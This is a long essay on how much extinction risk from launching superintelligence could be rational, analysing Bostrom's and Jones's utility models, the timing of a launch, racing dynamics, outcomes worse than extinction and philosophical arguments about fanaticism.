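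In Bostrom's units, 40 years of expected life today shrink to about 18, and a successful launch that makes life twice as good is worth about 65. The exponential function has a ceiling of 250, and the utility of success is less than a quarter of that. For a choice between launching now and never launching, the cutoff for acceptable risk is 72% if utility is linear, 61% with the power function and 69% with the exponential one. The bounded exponential function is thus less cautious than the power function here, because Bostrom picked κ to make both equally curved at 65 units, which leaves the exponential one straighter below that point. The exponential function becomes the more cautious one when the prize is much larger. But with such a high ceiling, this check is weak evidence about people for whom extra years stop adding value sooner.

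### Evidence from health surveys

The curves come from research on quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as a fraction of a year in good health. A time trade-off question asks how many healthy years would be as good as a longer period of illness. Abellán-Perpiñán, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2006), in *Towards a better QALY model*, used people's answers about 43 chronic conditions to predict their answers about lives in which health changes over time. A power function predicted these answers clearly better than a linear or an exponential one. In another study, *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, 5,367 people chose between longer lives with health problems and shorter lives without them. The results also rejected a linear relationship and supported a power function.

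Some evidence suggests that utility curves less than Bostrom assumes. *Prospect theory in the health domain* (2013) measured the utility of life duration separately from people's attitudes to probabilities, and found it almost linear for gains. People still avoided gambles over gains in life duration, but pessimism about the odds could explain this. A person who refuses Bostrom's coin flip might therefore value the extra years almost as much as the first ones.

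Time trade-off questions also involve no risk, so impatience can look like diminishing value. Someone who cares less about later years simply because they are later will give up some of them for little in return. Bostrom's models discount future years and then apply a curve estimated from answers to these questions, so they may count impatience twice and come out too cautious.

A bigger problem, as with incomes nobody has had, is that surveys like these cover periods within a normal lifetime, while Bostrom's reward lasts 1,400 years. A person whose utility follows the γ = 0.26 curve for 80 years and then stays flat would accept at most a 40% risk to get 1,400 years, while someone whose utility keeps rising along the curve would accept up to 93%.

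The choice of utility function matters just as much for cautious people. Two people with 40 years left might each accept at most a 10% risk of death to double that time. The one with exponential utility would never accept a risk above 11%, however long the life offered, while the one with power utility would accept a 42% risk for 1,400 years and higher risks for longer lives.

### Whether a life can be long enough

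Without data on very long lives, the case for a ceiling has to rest on argument. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living far beyond that age is not much better, because the cup is already full. The "fair innings" argument in medical ethics instead gives priority to people who would otherwise miss out on a normal lifespan. If everyone normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably grow to 500 as well, but on the full cup view, living far beyond 70 would still not be much better.

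If years beyond 70 add no value for a 30-year-old who expects to reach that age, the only remaining reward is living better. If γ = 2 limits how good each year can be, the highest risk this person would accept returns to 14.3%. But if a year could become ten times as good, the same person would accept a 90% risk. The acceptable risk therefore stays low only if there are low limits on both the quality of a year and the number of years that count.

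Bostrom rejects the full cup view because it confuses age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often accompany it. Restored youth, shared with friends and family who also stay healthy, might be worth having at any age. Bostrom also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Those still alive a year later were even less willing to trade time for health. This is good evidence that life after 70 remains valuable to the people living it. It is much weaker evidence that the value keeps growing for centuries, since the patients were deciding about a single year.

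The philosopher Bernard Williams offered a deeper argument for a limit in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). The essay is named after a Karel Čapek play about a 342-year-old woman whom an elixir has kept at age 42 for three centuries. Everything has come to bore her, and she finally refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought an ordinary death harms people because it cuts off the projects and attachments that give them a reason to go on living. But he argued that an endless life faces a dilemma. If a person's character stays the same, everything that could matter to someone of that character will eventually have happened. If it changes enough to keep life interesting, the later person may care about such different things that the original person has no reason to look forward to that life.

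John Martin Fischer, in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), replied that many pleasures are repeatable. People can keep enjoying music and good food if they leave enough time between occasions. The other half of the dilemma seems to count against ordinary lives too, because they also involve great changes of character. A ten-year-old will care about very different things at fifty, but still has good reason to want to reach fifty.

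Even if Williams is right, boredom may set in too late to limit the acceptable risk much. Suppose the next 300 years are all equally good and later years add nothing. The cutoff is still 1 − 40/300, or 87%. Boredom alone would lower it to 10% only if years added nothing after about the next 44, which is four more than the average person already expects to live.

Gradual changes of character could set a stricter limit. If a person cares about each future year 3% less than the one before, because their future self will have less and less in common with them, the value of a life follows the exponential function with κ of about 0.03. No length of life then justifies a risk above about 30%. The 3% rate is an assumption, and people who feel as attached to their distant future as to next year would have no such limit.

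### Objections to counting expected years

Häggström, whose drawbridge analogy opened the discussion of acceptable risk, criticizes Bostrom's whole approach. *Full speed ahead!* argues that considering only existing people lets Bostrom argue for speed but disown the recommendation when challenged. Häggström also complains that Bostrom's paper counts people's wellbeing but largely ignores their other preferences. He guesses that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would dismiss the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Finally, Häggström argues that a gamble with everyone's life should need the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

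Bostrom has answered similar complaints from other readers. He agrees that people care about more than their own years, but thinks that concern for children, which favors waiting, is balanced by concern for parents, which favors speed. He thinks the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk. On consent, he points out that a surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, and that studying the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it. He concedes that people may well quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration.

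The reply about the end of the world is the weakest of these. Many people alive today want humanity to continue, so even an analysis restricted to existing people has a reason to include that wish. If the average person values humanity's survival as much as 1,000 extra years of their own life, they lose the equivalent of 1,040 years in an extinction instead of 40, and the cutoff falls from 97% to 57%.

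Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the surviving 3% a life of 1,400 years. The average is 42 years per person, more than the present 40, so launching is the better choice under the model. Most people would find this deal monstrous. But a 97% chance that everyone dies seems even worse to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the survivors of the first deal could have descendants.

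Bostrom replies that he meant the model to show only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He adds that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the consequences are the same. A lottery would also give everyone equal chances but leave them with extremely unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians would find objectionable in itself.

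These replies give reasons to think the certain deaths are worse than the model implies, but they don't make the gamble with everyone's life better. A different utility function for years of life wouldn't help either. If a lottery picks the survivors, each person faces the same prospect in both cases, so the sum of expected utilities is the same, as it is for Jones's planner, whether or not utility is bounded. A planner can value the two cases differently only by caring about something beyond each person's prospect, such as equality among the people affected or the survival of humanity.

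## Waiting, and losses as large as the gains

A society that declines to launch a dangerous AI today can still launch a safer one later. Most of the models so far leave this out because they compare launching now with never launching. If society can wait, even an unlimited reward doesn't justify launching now at high risk, because extinction would forfeit the reward too. Losses may also be unlimited, since some outcomes could be far worse than extinction.

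### Astronomical waste

The best-known argument for patience starts from the enormous loss that delay would cause. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers can run conscious minds, the loss is about 10^29 lives a second.

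These figures seem to make speed the most important goal for a total utilitarian, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If a settled future would last a billion years at a steady population, a delay of 10 million years costs 1% of it. One extra percentage point of extinction risk costs the same. Bostrom therefore held that a cut of one percentage point in existential risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years. (Existential risk includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.)

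The number of lives per second doesn't affect this comparison, because doubling it doubles both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction. Even someone who thinks that value grows without limit as lives are added has no reason to hurry if waiting makes success noticeably more likely.

The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes that the argument applies to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the galaxy empty, but an AI that killed everyone could go on to settle it. Extinction would then be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but not an astronomical loss.

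This objection depends on how much the AI's civilization would be worth. If there is even a 10% chance that it would be worth nothing, perhaps because its members weren't conscious, one percentage point of extinction risk still outweighs a million years of delay. The essay's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a delay has astronomical value only if it permanently improves the odds of a good future, and nobody can reliably predict effects over such long periods. If AI will eventually replace humanity anyway, postponing this by a decade gains very little on the scale of billions of years.

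Bostrom's conclusion also changes for people who care only about those already alive. For them, the reward counts only if existing people survive to receive it, so they must weigh deaths from old age during the delay against deaths in a catastrophe. Bostrom recognized this in 2003 but first calculated the balance in the 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

### The highest risk worth taking now

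The calculation uses annual mortality before launch (m0), the rate at which people discount the future (ρ), and the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of a launch (r). If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

Suppose the prize is so large that only the chance of getting it matters, people don't discount the future, and 2.5% of them die each year. If the risk of extinction is 50%, launching today gives each person a 50% chance of the prize. If the risk falls to 45% after a year, waiting is better, because each person has a 97.5% chance of surviving the year and so a 53.6% chance of the prize. But if the risk starts at 10% and falls to 9%, launching today gives a 90% chance, and waiting a year gives only 88.7%.

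At the break-even risk p, the two effects of a short wait cancel out. Waiting reduces the value of a successful launch at the rate m0 + ρ, and it turns failures into successes at the rate rp. Both effects are proportional to the size of the prize, which drops out:

(m0 + ρ)(1 − p) = rp

p = (m0 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ + r)

Bostrom derives this as the highest risk at which immediate launch is best "even for an infinite prize". He sets m0 at 2.5%, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the limit is 34% with a 3% discount rate and 19% without discounting.

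The last row of the table goes beyond Bostrom's paper, which considers only existing people. It applies to someone who cares only about whether humanity survives to enjoy the prize. Ordinary deaths then don't count, so m0 becomes the annual risk of extinction from other causes, here 0.1%.

| What waiting costs each year | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
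| 2.5% mortality and 3% discounting | 85% | 34% | 7% |
| 2.5% mortality | 71% | 19% | 3% |
| 0.1% background extinction risk | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

For a finite prize, the limit is the earlier cutoff for a now-or-never launch multiplied by the fraction above. A life expectancy of 1,400 years had a cutoff of 97%, so with no discounting and risk falling by 10% a year, the limit for launching immediately is 97% × 19%, or just under 19%. For infinite consumption with γ = 2 and no change in mortality, the 14.3% cutoff becomes a limit of 2.7%. A ceiling on utility still makes people more cautious, but removing it can't raise the limit above 19%.

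If the initial risk is 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years for the 1,400-year prize and 9.1 years for an infinite prize. However, an infinite prize rules out waiting forever. If the risk stops falling, r is zero and the limit becomes 100%. The size of the prize therefore has a large effect on whether to launch at all and a small effect on when.

Binder reached the same balance in a 2021 model that Bostrom cites. Binder's decision-maker cares only about the probability that humanity reaches a good long-term future. The best time to launch is when the annual percentage growth in the chance of success equals the annual background risk of extinction. With a background risk of 0.1% and launch risk falling by 10% a year, this again gives a limit on launch risk of about 1%. People who agree on the danger of AI may still disagree about timing because they see different background risks. A government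 that sees a 1% annual chance of its own destruction in a war, and cares mainly about its own survival, has a limit of about 9%.

Bostrom's limits for existing people are probably too high for short delays. By his figure, about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The model's rate is about three times as high because a constant death rate has to be 2.5% to produce a life expectancy of 40 years, while real deaths are concentrated in old age. With a rate of 0.8%, the limit without discounting falls from 19% to about 7%. For delays of decades, the rate would rise as the people alive today grew old.

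Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then test the real system and use it to help with the research. The table shows why a pause at that point is attractive. If risk is falling by 50% a year, a planner with a 3% discount rate should launch immediately only if the risk is below 7%. Once the easy improvements run out and progress slows to 1% a year, the limit rises to 85%, so the planner launches even if a substantial risk remains. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

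### When waiting doesn't help

The case for waiting depends on safety progress. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan models the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Gan takes the numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development continues at full speed.

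In Gan's scenario, devoting all of a lab's computing power to safety would halve the danger every 2.9 months. A lab could do this first, then follow its original development path with a delay of up to a year. This would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 8% even if safety research were somewhat less productive than assumed. But if research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan could keep the monthly danger below Gan's ceiling without delaying development by more than a year.

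If the risk of a launch fell as fast as Gan's scenario suggests, the highest acceptable risk for launching immediately would be about 2%, even with a 3% discount rate and an infinite prize. If the risk fell by 1% a year, the limit would be 85%. Uncertainty about safety research therefore matters at least as much here as uncertainty about the utility function.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that halting AI development would mostly interrupt the process that makes technology safer. Cars, planes and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems they found. The essay would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. The historical pattern is a good reason to deploy systems whose failures are survivable, but it gives much less support for launching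 one that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to fix the problem.

A developer that waits may also be unable to stop a rival from launching. Suppose a rival will launch next month with a 30% risk of extinction, and a careful developer could launch today with a 20% risk. If the reward is the same, launching today is better for the world whether utility is bounded or not. But each developer may believe that the other is the more dangerous one.

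Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms in this position. Each firm profits from more advanced technology, but pushing the frontier further may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop only if the other does. If firms immediately see each other stop, and each knows the other is rational, they will stop at or before a definite point. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may keep racing until a disaster. If each firm strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, racing until a disaster is the only possible result.

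The heads of two leading AI companies have described a similar problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

The outlook may be less bleak for governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states and finds that a state's best response is to pause once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold, which depends on the gap between the two states' capabilities. A state that expects a catastrophe to destroy it along with its rival gains little from winning the race. But this only helps if governments recognize the danger, and they may disagree about how large it is.

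Bostrom worries that a temporary moratorium could become a permanent ban. For someone who cares about an infinite prize, an annual chance of losing it through a ban has the same effect as extra mortality. With a 3% discount rate and launch risk falling by 10% a year, a 5% annual chance of a permanent ban raises the limit from 34% to 50%.

Rising dangers from other sources also favor an earlier launch. Gan notes that a pause stops the danger from training stronger models but not the danger from models already in use. Bostrom thinks nearly superintelligent systems might spread biological weapons or provoke a war. If annual mortality doubled to 5%, the 34% limit would rise to 43%. Medical progress would have the opposite effect. If people could already expect to live 1,400 years without superintelligence, the limit without discounting would fall from 19% to 0.7%.

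### More weight on the future

*Astronomical Waste* implies that people who care more about the distant future should accept less extinction risk. In Jones's model of a single decision about AI, this is true if AI only raises consumption. Let R be the planner's effective discount rate, which was 2% in the earlier examples. With γ = 2, the cutoff for infinite consumption is

p* = R / (7(R + 0.02))

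This is 7.1% when R is 2% and 0.7% when R is 0.1%. In the limit as R approaches zero, the planner would accept no risk of extinction, because the gain from infinite consumption stays finite while the value of the future at stake grows without limit.

Longer lives reverse this result. When R is 0.55%, halving mortality raises the cutoff to 91%, because it also lowers R by half a percentage point. If utility per person stays constant, the value of the future is proportional to 1/R. Cutting R from 2% to 1.5% therefore makes the future only a third more valuable, but cutting it from 0.55% to 0.05% makes it 11 times as valuable. Extra consumption adds almost nothing to this, so the cutoff is above 90% for every γ that Jones considers. If R started at 0.5%, AI would reduce it to zero, and the future would have infinite value.

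Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out the option to delay while AI becomes safer. Adding this option removes most of the reversal. A planner with an R of 0.55% is patient enough to place enormous value on longer lives, and would accept a 91% risk if the choice were now or never. But this patience also means that the planner loses very little by waiting a year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the planner should launch immediately only if the risk is below about 5%.

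### Outcomes worse than extinction

A launch could also end in something worse than extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship that tortures its subjects or vast numbers of digital minds living in misery. If utility has no lower bound, a bad enough outcome of this kind can bring the risk cutoff arbitrarily close to zero.

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) considers tiny chances of enormous losses as well as enormous gains. Negative fanaticism is the thesis that for any sure loss and any positive probability, some finite harm is so bad that it is better to accept the sure loss than to risk the harm at that probability. Expected utility theory implies this thesis if utility has no lower bound.

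Such outcomes may also be possible if the AI isn't launched. An online *Summary* of Tarsney's paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism* stresses that real choices usually change the chances of very good and very bad outcomes that were already possible. A negative fanatic should therefore compare the chance of the worst outcomes with and without a launch. If launching makes them less likely, negative fanaticism can require launching, even at a high risk of extinction.

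In the next example, launching has a 20% chance of causing extinction, a 1-in-10,000 chance of bringing paradise and a 1-in-10,000 chance of bringing lasting misery. Otherwise it brings ordinary success, with a utility of 6.9. Paradise has a utility of 1 million if utility has no ceiling and 7 if it has one. Misery has a utility of −1 million if utility has no floor and −7 if it has one. The table gives the expected utility of launching, of declining when there is already a 2-in-10,000 chance of misery, and of declining when there is not.

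| Utility function | Launch | Decline, no chance of misery | Decline, 2-in-10,000 chance of misery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling and floor | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Ceiling only | −94.5 | 6.0 | −194.0 |
| Floor only | 105.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Neither | 5.5 | 6.0 | −194.0 |

With both a ceiling and a floor on utility, the planner declines in both cases because of the 20% risk of extinction. With only a floor, the chance of paradise makes launching better in both cases. With only a ceiling, the planner declines if misery can come only from the launch, but launches if doing so halves the chance of misery. With neither limit, the planner makes the same choices as with only a ceiling, but only because paradise and misery are equally likely and equally extreme in this example. If paradise were twice as good, the planner would launch in both cases. Unbounded utility therefore makes the decision depend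 on the most extreme outcomes, whose sizes and probabilities are the hardest to estimate, and doesn't favor boldness in general.

A utility function with a ceiling but no floor has a disturbing implication. In the last column, declining has an expected utility of −194 and extinction has a utility of zero, so the planner would prefer certain extinction to a world that is almost certain to stay good but has a 2-in-10,000 chance of becoming terrible. Anyone who rejects this preference has a reason to suspect that utility has a floor, just as anyone who refuses to bet the world on a tiny chance of paradise has a reason to suspect that it has a ceiling.

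The γ = 2 function in Jones's models, 7 − 1/k, has an upper bound but no lower bound, because it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. At 1% of today's consumption, or $400 a year, utility is −93. The function also implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, which is absurd because billions of people live on less and want to keep living. Its shape is therefore no more trustworthy at very low consumption than at very high consumption. Jones's results don't depend on its shape at very low consumption, because people in those models either die or get richer.

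It is unclear whether launching makes the worst outcomes more or less likely. A badly designed superintelligence could create suffering on a scale that humans never could. But Bostrom suggests that a well-designed one could help prevent wars and other disasters, and warns that enforcing a pause might require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. A negative fanatic could have to launch at a 90% risk of extinction if they thought launching slightly reduced the chance of the worst outcomes, or refuse at a 0.1% risk if they thought it slightly increased that chance.

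## Fanaticism: tiny chances of vast gains

Several philosophers have argued for fanaticism from premises much weaker than expected utility theory. If they are right, a ceiling on utility is hard to defend, whatever surveys and spending habits suggest about the shape of the utility function.

Fanaticism means that for any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is some finite good y such that getting y with probability p, and otherwise a fixed baseline outcome, is better than getting x for certain. The required y can depend on x and p, so a fanatic can turn down a long shot if its prize is too small, but would accept some finite prize at any odds.

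*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) illustrates the thesis with a choice between two charities. A $2,000 donation to the first would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The second researches a speculative way to run human minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, and the same donation would have a 1 in 10^100 chance of making that research succeed. A fanatic who sees no limit to the value of extra lives must prefer the research if success would create enough blissful lives.

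Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable, and cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. The experiment is a good reason to distrust the intuitions of people who ignore a 1% risk, but a weaker reason to distrust those of people who take a 1% risk seriously and still refuse to bet a life on a 1 in 10^100 chance.

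### Why fanaticism requires unbounded utility

An expected utility maximiser is fanatical exactly when their utility has no upper bound. To see why, let the baseline have a utility of zero and let u(x) be the utility of the sure good.

If utility is unbounded, some finite prize y has utility greater than u(x)/p. A gamble that gives y with probability p has expected utility p × u(y), which is greater than u(x), so the gamble is better than x.

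If utility never exceeds a ceiling B, fanaticism is false. Let x be any sure good with positive utility, and let p be any probability below u(x)/B. A gamble that pays a prize with probability p and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of at most pB, which is less than u(x), so no prize can make the gamble better than x.

In the AI choice, the baseline is extinction, the sure good is the status quo, and p is the chance that a launch succeeds. Fanaticism then implies that for any extinction risk below 100%, some finite reward would justify launching. With Jones's logarithmic function, a one-in-a-million chance of survival would be worth taking if success multiplied consumption by a number with about 2.6 million digits. With γ = 2, no reward raises the acceptable risk above 14.3%.

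### What rejecting fanaticism leaves open

Most estimates of AI's chance of success are far from tiny. The AI company heads mentioned earlier put the chance of avoiding doom at about 75–90%, and even Gan's scenario has a one-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe. An online encyclopedia entry, *Pascal's mugging*, warns that people sometimes apply that label to any high-stakes choice, though it refers to tiny chances of vast stakes.

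Rejecting fanaticism means only that some chance of success is too small for any reward to make up for it. A person can therefore reject fanaticism and still accept a 10% or 30% risk of extinction. Someone whose utility function has γ = 1.01 is an example, since that function has a ceiling but treats realistic rewards almost exactly as the logarithm does.

If utility has no upper bound, even a tiny chance of a vast gain can determine which choice is better. In the earlier example, a 1-in-10,000 chance of paradise made an otherwise bad launch the better choice. A low enough upper bound rules out this kind of argument.

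### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas begin their argument with a person on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and their probability by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
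|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks like an excellent deal, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

A person with a bounded utility function stops trading very early. With the exponential function for years of life (κ = 0.03), for example, they accept three trades, which leaves them with a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years. They refuse the fourth, which offers 10,000 years, and would refuse it even if it offered a billion, because 1,000 years already gives them almost the maximum utility. With Bostrom's power function (γ = 0.26), which is unbounded, they accept every trade because each one multiplies their expected utility by about 5.5.

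### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas turn the example into a trilemma, which applies to every theory of how to rank prospects and not just to expected utility theory. They show that such a theory must have at least one of these properties:

- Recklessness, their name for fanaticism.
- Timidity: however strictly one defines a "slight" fall in probability, there is some payoff and some slight fall in its probability that no increase in the payoff can make up for.
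- Non-transitivity: some prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method, starting with a sure good. If the theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a fall in probability that is slight by some fixed standard. A finite number of these falls will take the probability from 100% to any positive level. For example, if each trade cuts the probability by 0.1% of its current value, 13,809 trades will take it below one in a million. Each prospect in the chain is better than the one before, so if the ranking is transitive, the last is better than the first. This holds for any sure good and any positive final probability, so the theory is reckless.

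One could escape by giving up transitivity. The case for this is that different considerations seem to matter in different comparisons. The tenfold gain in years stands out when we compare neighboring tickets, but the near-certainty of death stands out when we compare the first ticket with the last. However, a person with cyclic preferences might pay for each swap around the cycle and end up with the original ticket and less money. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside.

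To get from the trilemma to fanaticism, one also has to reject timidity. Wilkinson does this with a premise called Minimal Tradeoffs. Under this premise, there is a fixed ratio r below 1 such that, whatever the payoff and its probability, a large enough increase in the payoff makes up for multiplying the probability by r.

The best reason to deny this premise is that it requires the same r to work for every payoff. The person who stopped at 1,000 years would still accept a small enough fall in probability for a longer life, but the fall would have to be less than one part in ten trillion. With a bounded utility function that never reaches its ceiling, some trade is always acceptable, but the largest acceptable fall shrinks as the payoff grows. Much of the appeal of Minimal Tradeoffs may come from the weaker claim that some trade is always acceptable, which doesn't imply fanaticism. Wilkinson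 concedes that someone might see little harm in rejecting Minimal Tradeoffs.

### Multiplying the stakes

Wilkinson's next argument uses Scale Independence, the premise that multiplying the value of every outcome in two prospects by the same positive number doesn't change which prospect is better. If fanaticism is false, there is some value v and some tiny probability ε such that no prize at probability ε is better than getting v for certain. Wilkinson then asks whether a prize at probability ε could be better than some smaller sure value.

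If so, Scale Independence fails. Suppose that an ε chance of some prize is better than a sure value of 1, but no prize is large enough to make an ε chance of it better than a sure value of 1,000. Multiplying both options in the first comparison by 1,000 then reverses their ranking.

Someone who rejects fanaticism but accepts Scale Independence must hold that, for some tiny probability ε, even the most trivial sure benefit beats every prize at probability ε. There must then be two probabilities between ε and certainty, as close together as one likes, where no prize at the lower probability beats even a trivial prize at the higher one. Otherwise a chain of trades like the devil's would lead back to fanaticism. Hardly anyone would accept such a sharp jump, so an opponent of fanaticism does better to reject Scale Independence.

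It seems reasonable for the choice between a gamble and a sure thing to depend on how much is at stake. A person might prefer a 50% chance of saving three lives to saving one for certain, but prefer saving a billion people for certain to a 50% chance of saving three billion. Wilkinson objects that units of value are arbitrary, so the ranking shouldn't depend on the scale. But changing the units only relabels the same outcomes, while saving a billion people instead of one is a different outcome. A bounded utility function can rank the gamble higher in the first choice and lower in the second, whatever units are used.

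### Lives in a distant galaxy

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timid theories make decisions depend on distant events that nobody can affect. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) reconstructs the argument from two main premises. The first, More is Better, is that a much higher chance of many more happy lives is better than a much lower chance of fewer. The second, Separability, is that adding the same distant prospect to both options never changes which is better.

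In this example, options X and Y create happy lives nearby, and nobody can influence the distant galaxy. The columns are three possible states of the world.

| Number of happy lives | 50% chance | 0.05% chance | 49.95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| X plus galaxy | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Y plus galaxy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

X is clearly better than Y, because it has 1,000 times the chance of creating nine times as many lives. By Separability, X is still better when we include the galaxy. But the choice is then between a 50% chance of 10,000 lives and a 50.05% chance of 1,000, which is almost exactly one of the devil's trades. The same construction works for any number of lives at which a timid theory starts to refuse such trades. The two premises and transitivity therefore imply fanaticism.

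Russell shows that Separability can't be true in general if only the number of happy lives matters, because it contradicts stochastic dominance. The proof uses a St Petersburg lottery W, which has a 1/2 chance of creating 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of creating 4 and a 1/8 chance of creating 8, with the number of lives doubling each time the chance halves. Lotteries X and Y each create one life fewer at each of these probabilities (1, 3, 7 and so on), so W dominates both. Applying Separability twice then implies that two copies of W are better than X and Y together.

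But an extra coin flip can link the lotteries. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many lives as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes. Each lottery keeps its original probabilities, but X and Y together always create exactly twice as many lives as W. Two copies of W also create exactly twice as many, so they can't be better than X and Y together.

Beckstead and Thomas need Separability only for prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. Russell proves that this restricted version avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism when combined with stochastic dominance and Compensation, the premise that a large enough improvement far away can make up for any loss nearby. But he doubts there is any reason to believe the restricted version that isn't equally a reason to believe the general one, which is false. That weakens the argument, but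 the table involves no lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, and it is still hard to see why the distant galaxy should matter there.

Some people care about how the universe as a whole turns out. A person who wants conscious life to continue somewhere may consider human extinction much worse if Earth is the only inhabited planet. That person has a principled reason to take fewer risks with AI if the galaxy is otherwise empty, even though nobody's choice affects whether it is.

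One can also avoid fanaticism by keeping Separability and denying Compensation. Russell describes a theory in which the nearby and distant parts of the universe each have a bounded utility, and the total utility is their sum. Distant events then never affect nearby decisions, and fanaticism is false. The drawback is that the location of lives matters, so dividing a huge population between two galaxies could be better than having the same people live equally happy lives in one.

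### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's Egyptology objection starts from a narrower premise, Background Independence, which is that adding the same *certain* outcome to both options doesn't change which is better. Philosophers have long used this idea to argue against the view that the best world is the one with the highest average wellbeing. On that view, whether you should have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Likewise, if a theory of risk violates Background Independence, whether you should take a gamble today could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt.

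Rejecting fanaticism doesn't by itself violate Background Independence. Russell's example is the utility function −2^(−n), a form of the exponential (CARA) function, where n is the number of happy lives. Utility never rises above zero, so the function rejects fanaticism about vast gains. Adding b lives to every outcome divides every utility by 2^b, which leaves all rankings the same.

If the function also covers miserable lives, as negative values of n, utility has no lower bound, and the result is extreme fanaticism about losses. Someone with this function would rather have ten miserable lives for certain than a 1 in 10^27 chance of 100 such lives.

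Wilkinson also addresses people who accept Background Independence but reject fanaticism. They hold that some tiny chance of a huge gain is no better than some small sure gain. But if they are uncertain enough about how much value the past contained, the long shot gives a better chance of reaching every level of *total* value, so it stochastically dominates the sure gain. Their uncertainty about events that nobody can change then makes the long shot better.

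This leads to the Indology objection, named after the study of India's history and culture. Suppose the uncertainty is about how much value the ancient Indus Valley civilization contained, and a scholar could spend years finding out exactly. Whatever the answer, Background Independence would then imply that the long shot is no better than the sure gain. The scholar must therefore judge the long shot better today while knowing that any complete answer would reverse this judgment. Wilkinson finds this even more absurd than fanaticism.

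Russell identifies the principle behind this complaint as Negative Reflection. If X would not be better than Y given any possible answer to some question, then X is not better than Y now. But fanatics who accept stochastic dominance violate this principle too. Fanaticism allows St Petersburg-style gambles that are better than any of their possible outcomes. If X and Y are two such gambles, stochastic dominance can imply that X is slightly better than Y. But whatever result X gives will be worse than the unplayed Y, so Negative Reflection implies that X was not better, which contradicts stochastic dominance.

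The premises of the Indology argument are therefore inconsistent, and two of them actually imply that fanaticism is false. Negative Reflection also causes trouble for anyone who thinks that some goods are neither better nor worse than each other nor equally good. Russell's example is a choice between a moving one-person show and a three-day hike. Compare these gambles:

- Y: the hike and a free sticker on heads, the show on tails.
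- X: the show on heads, the hike on tails.

Y has the same chances as X plus a chance of a sticker, so Y is better. But after the coin lands, the choice is between the show and the hike, and neither is better than the other.

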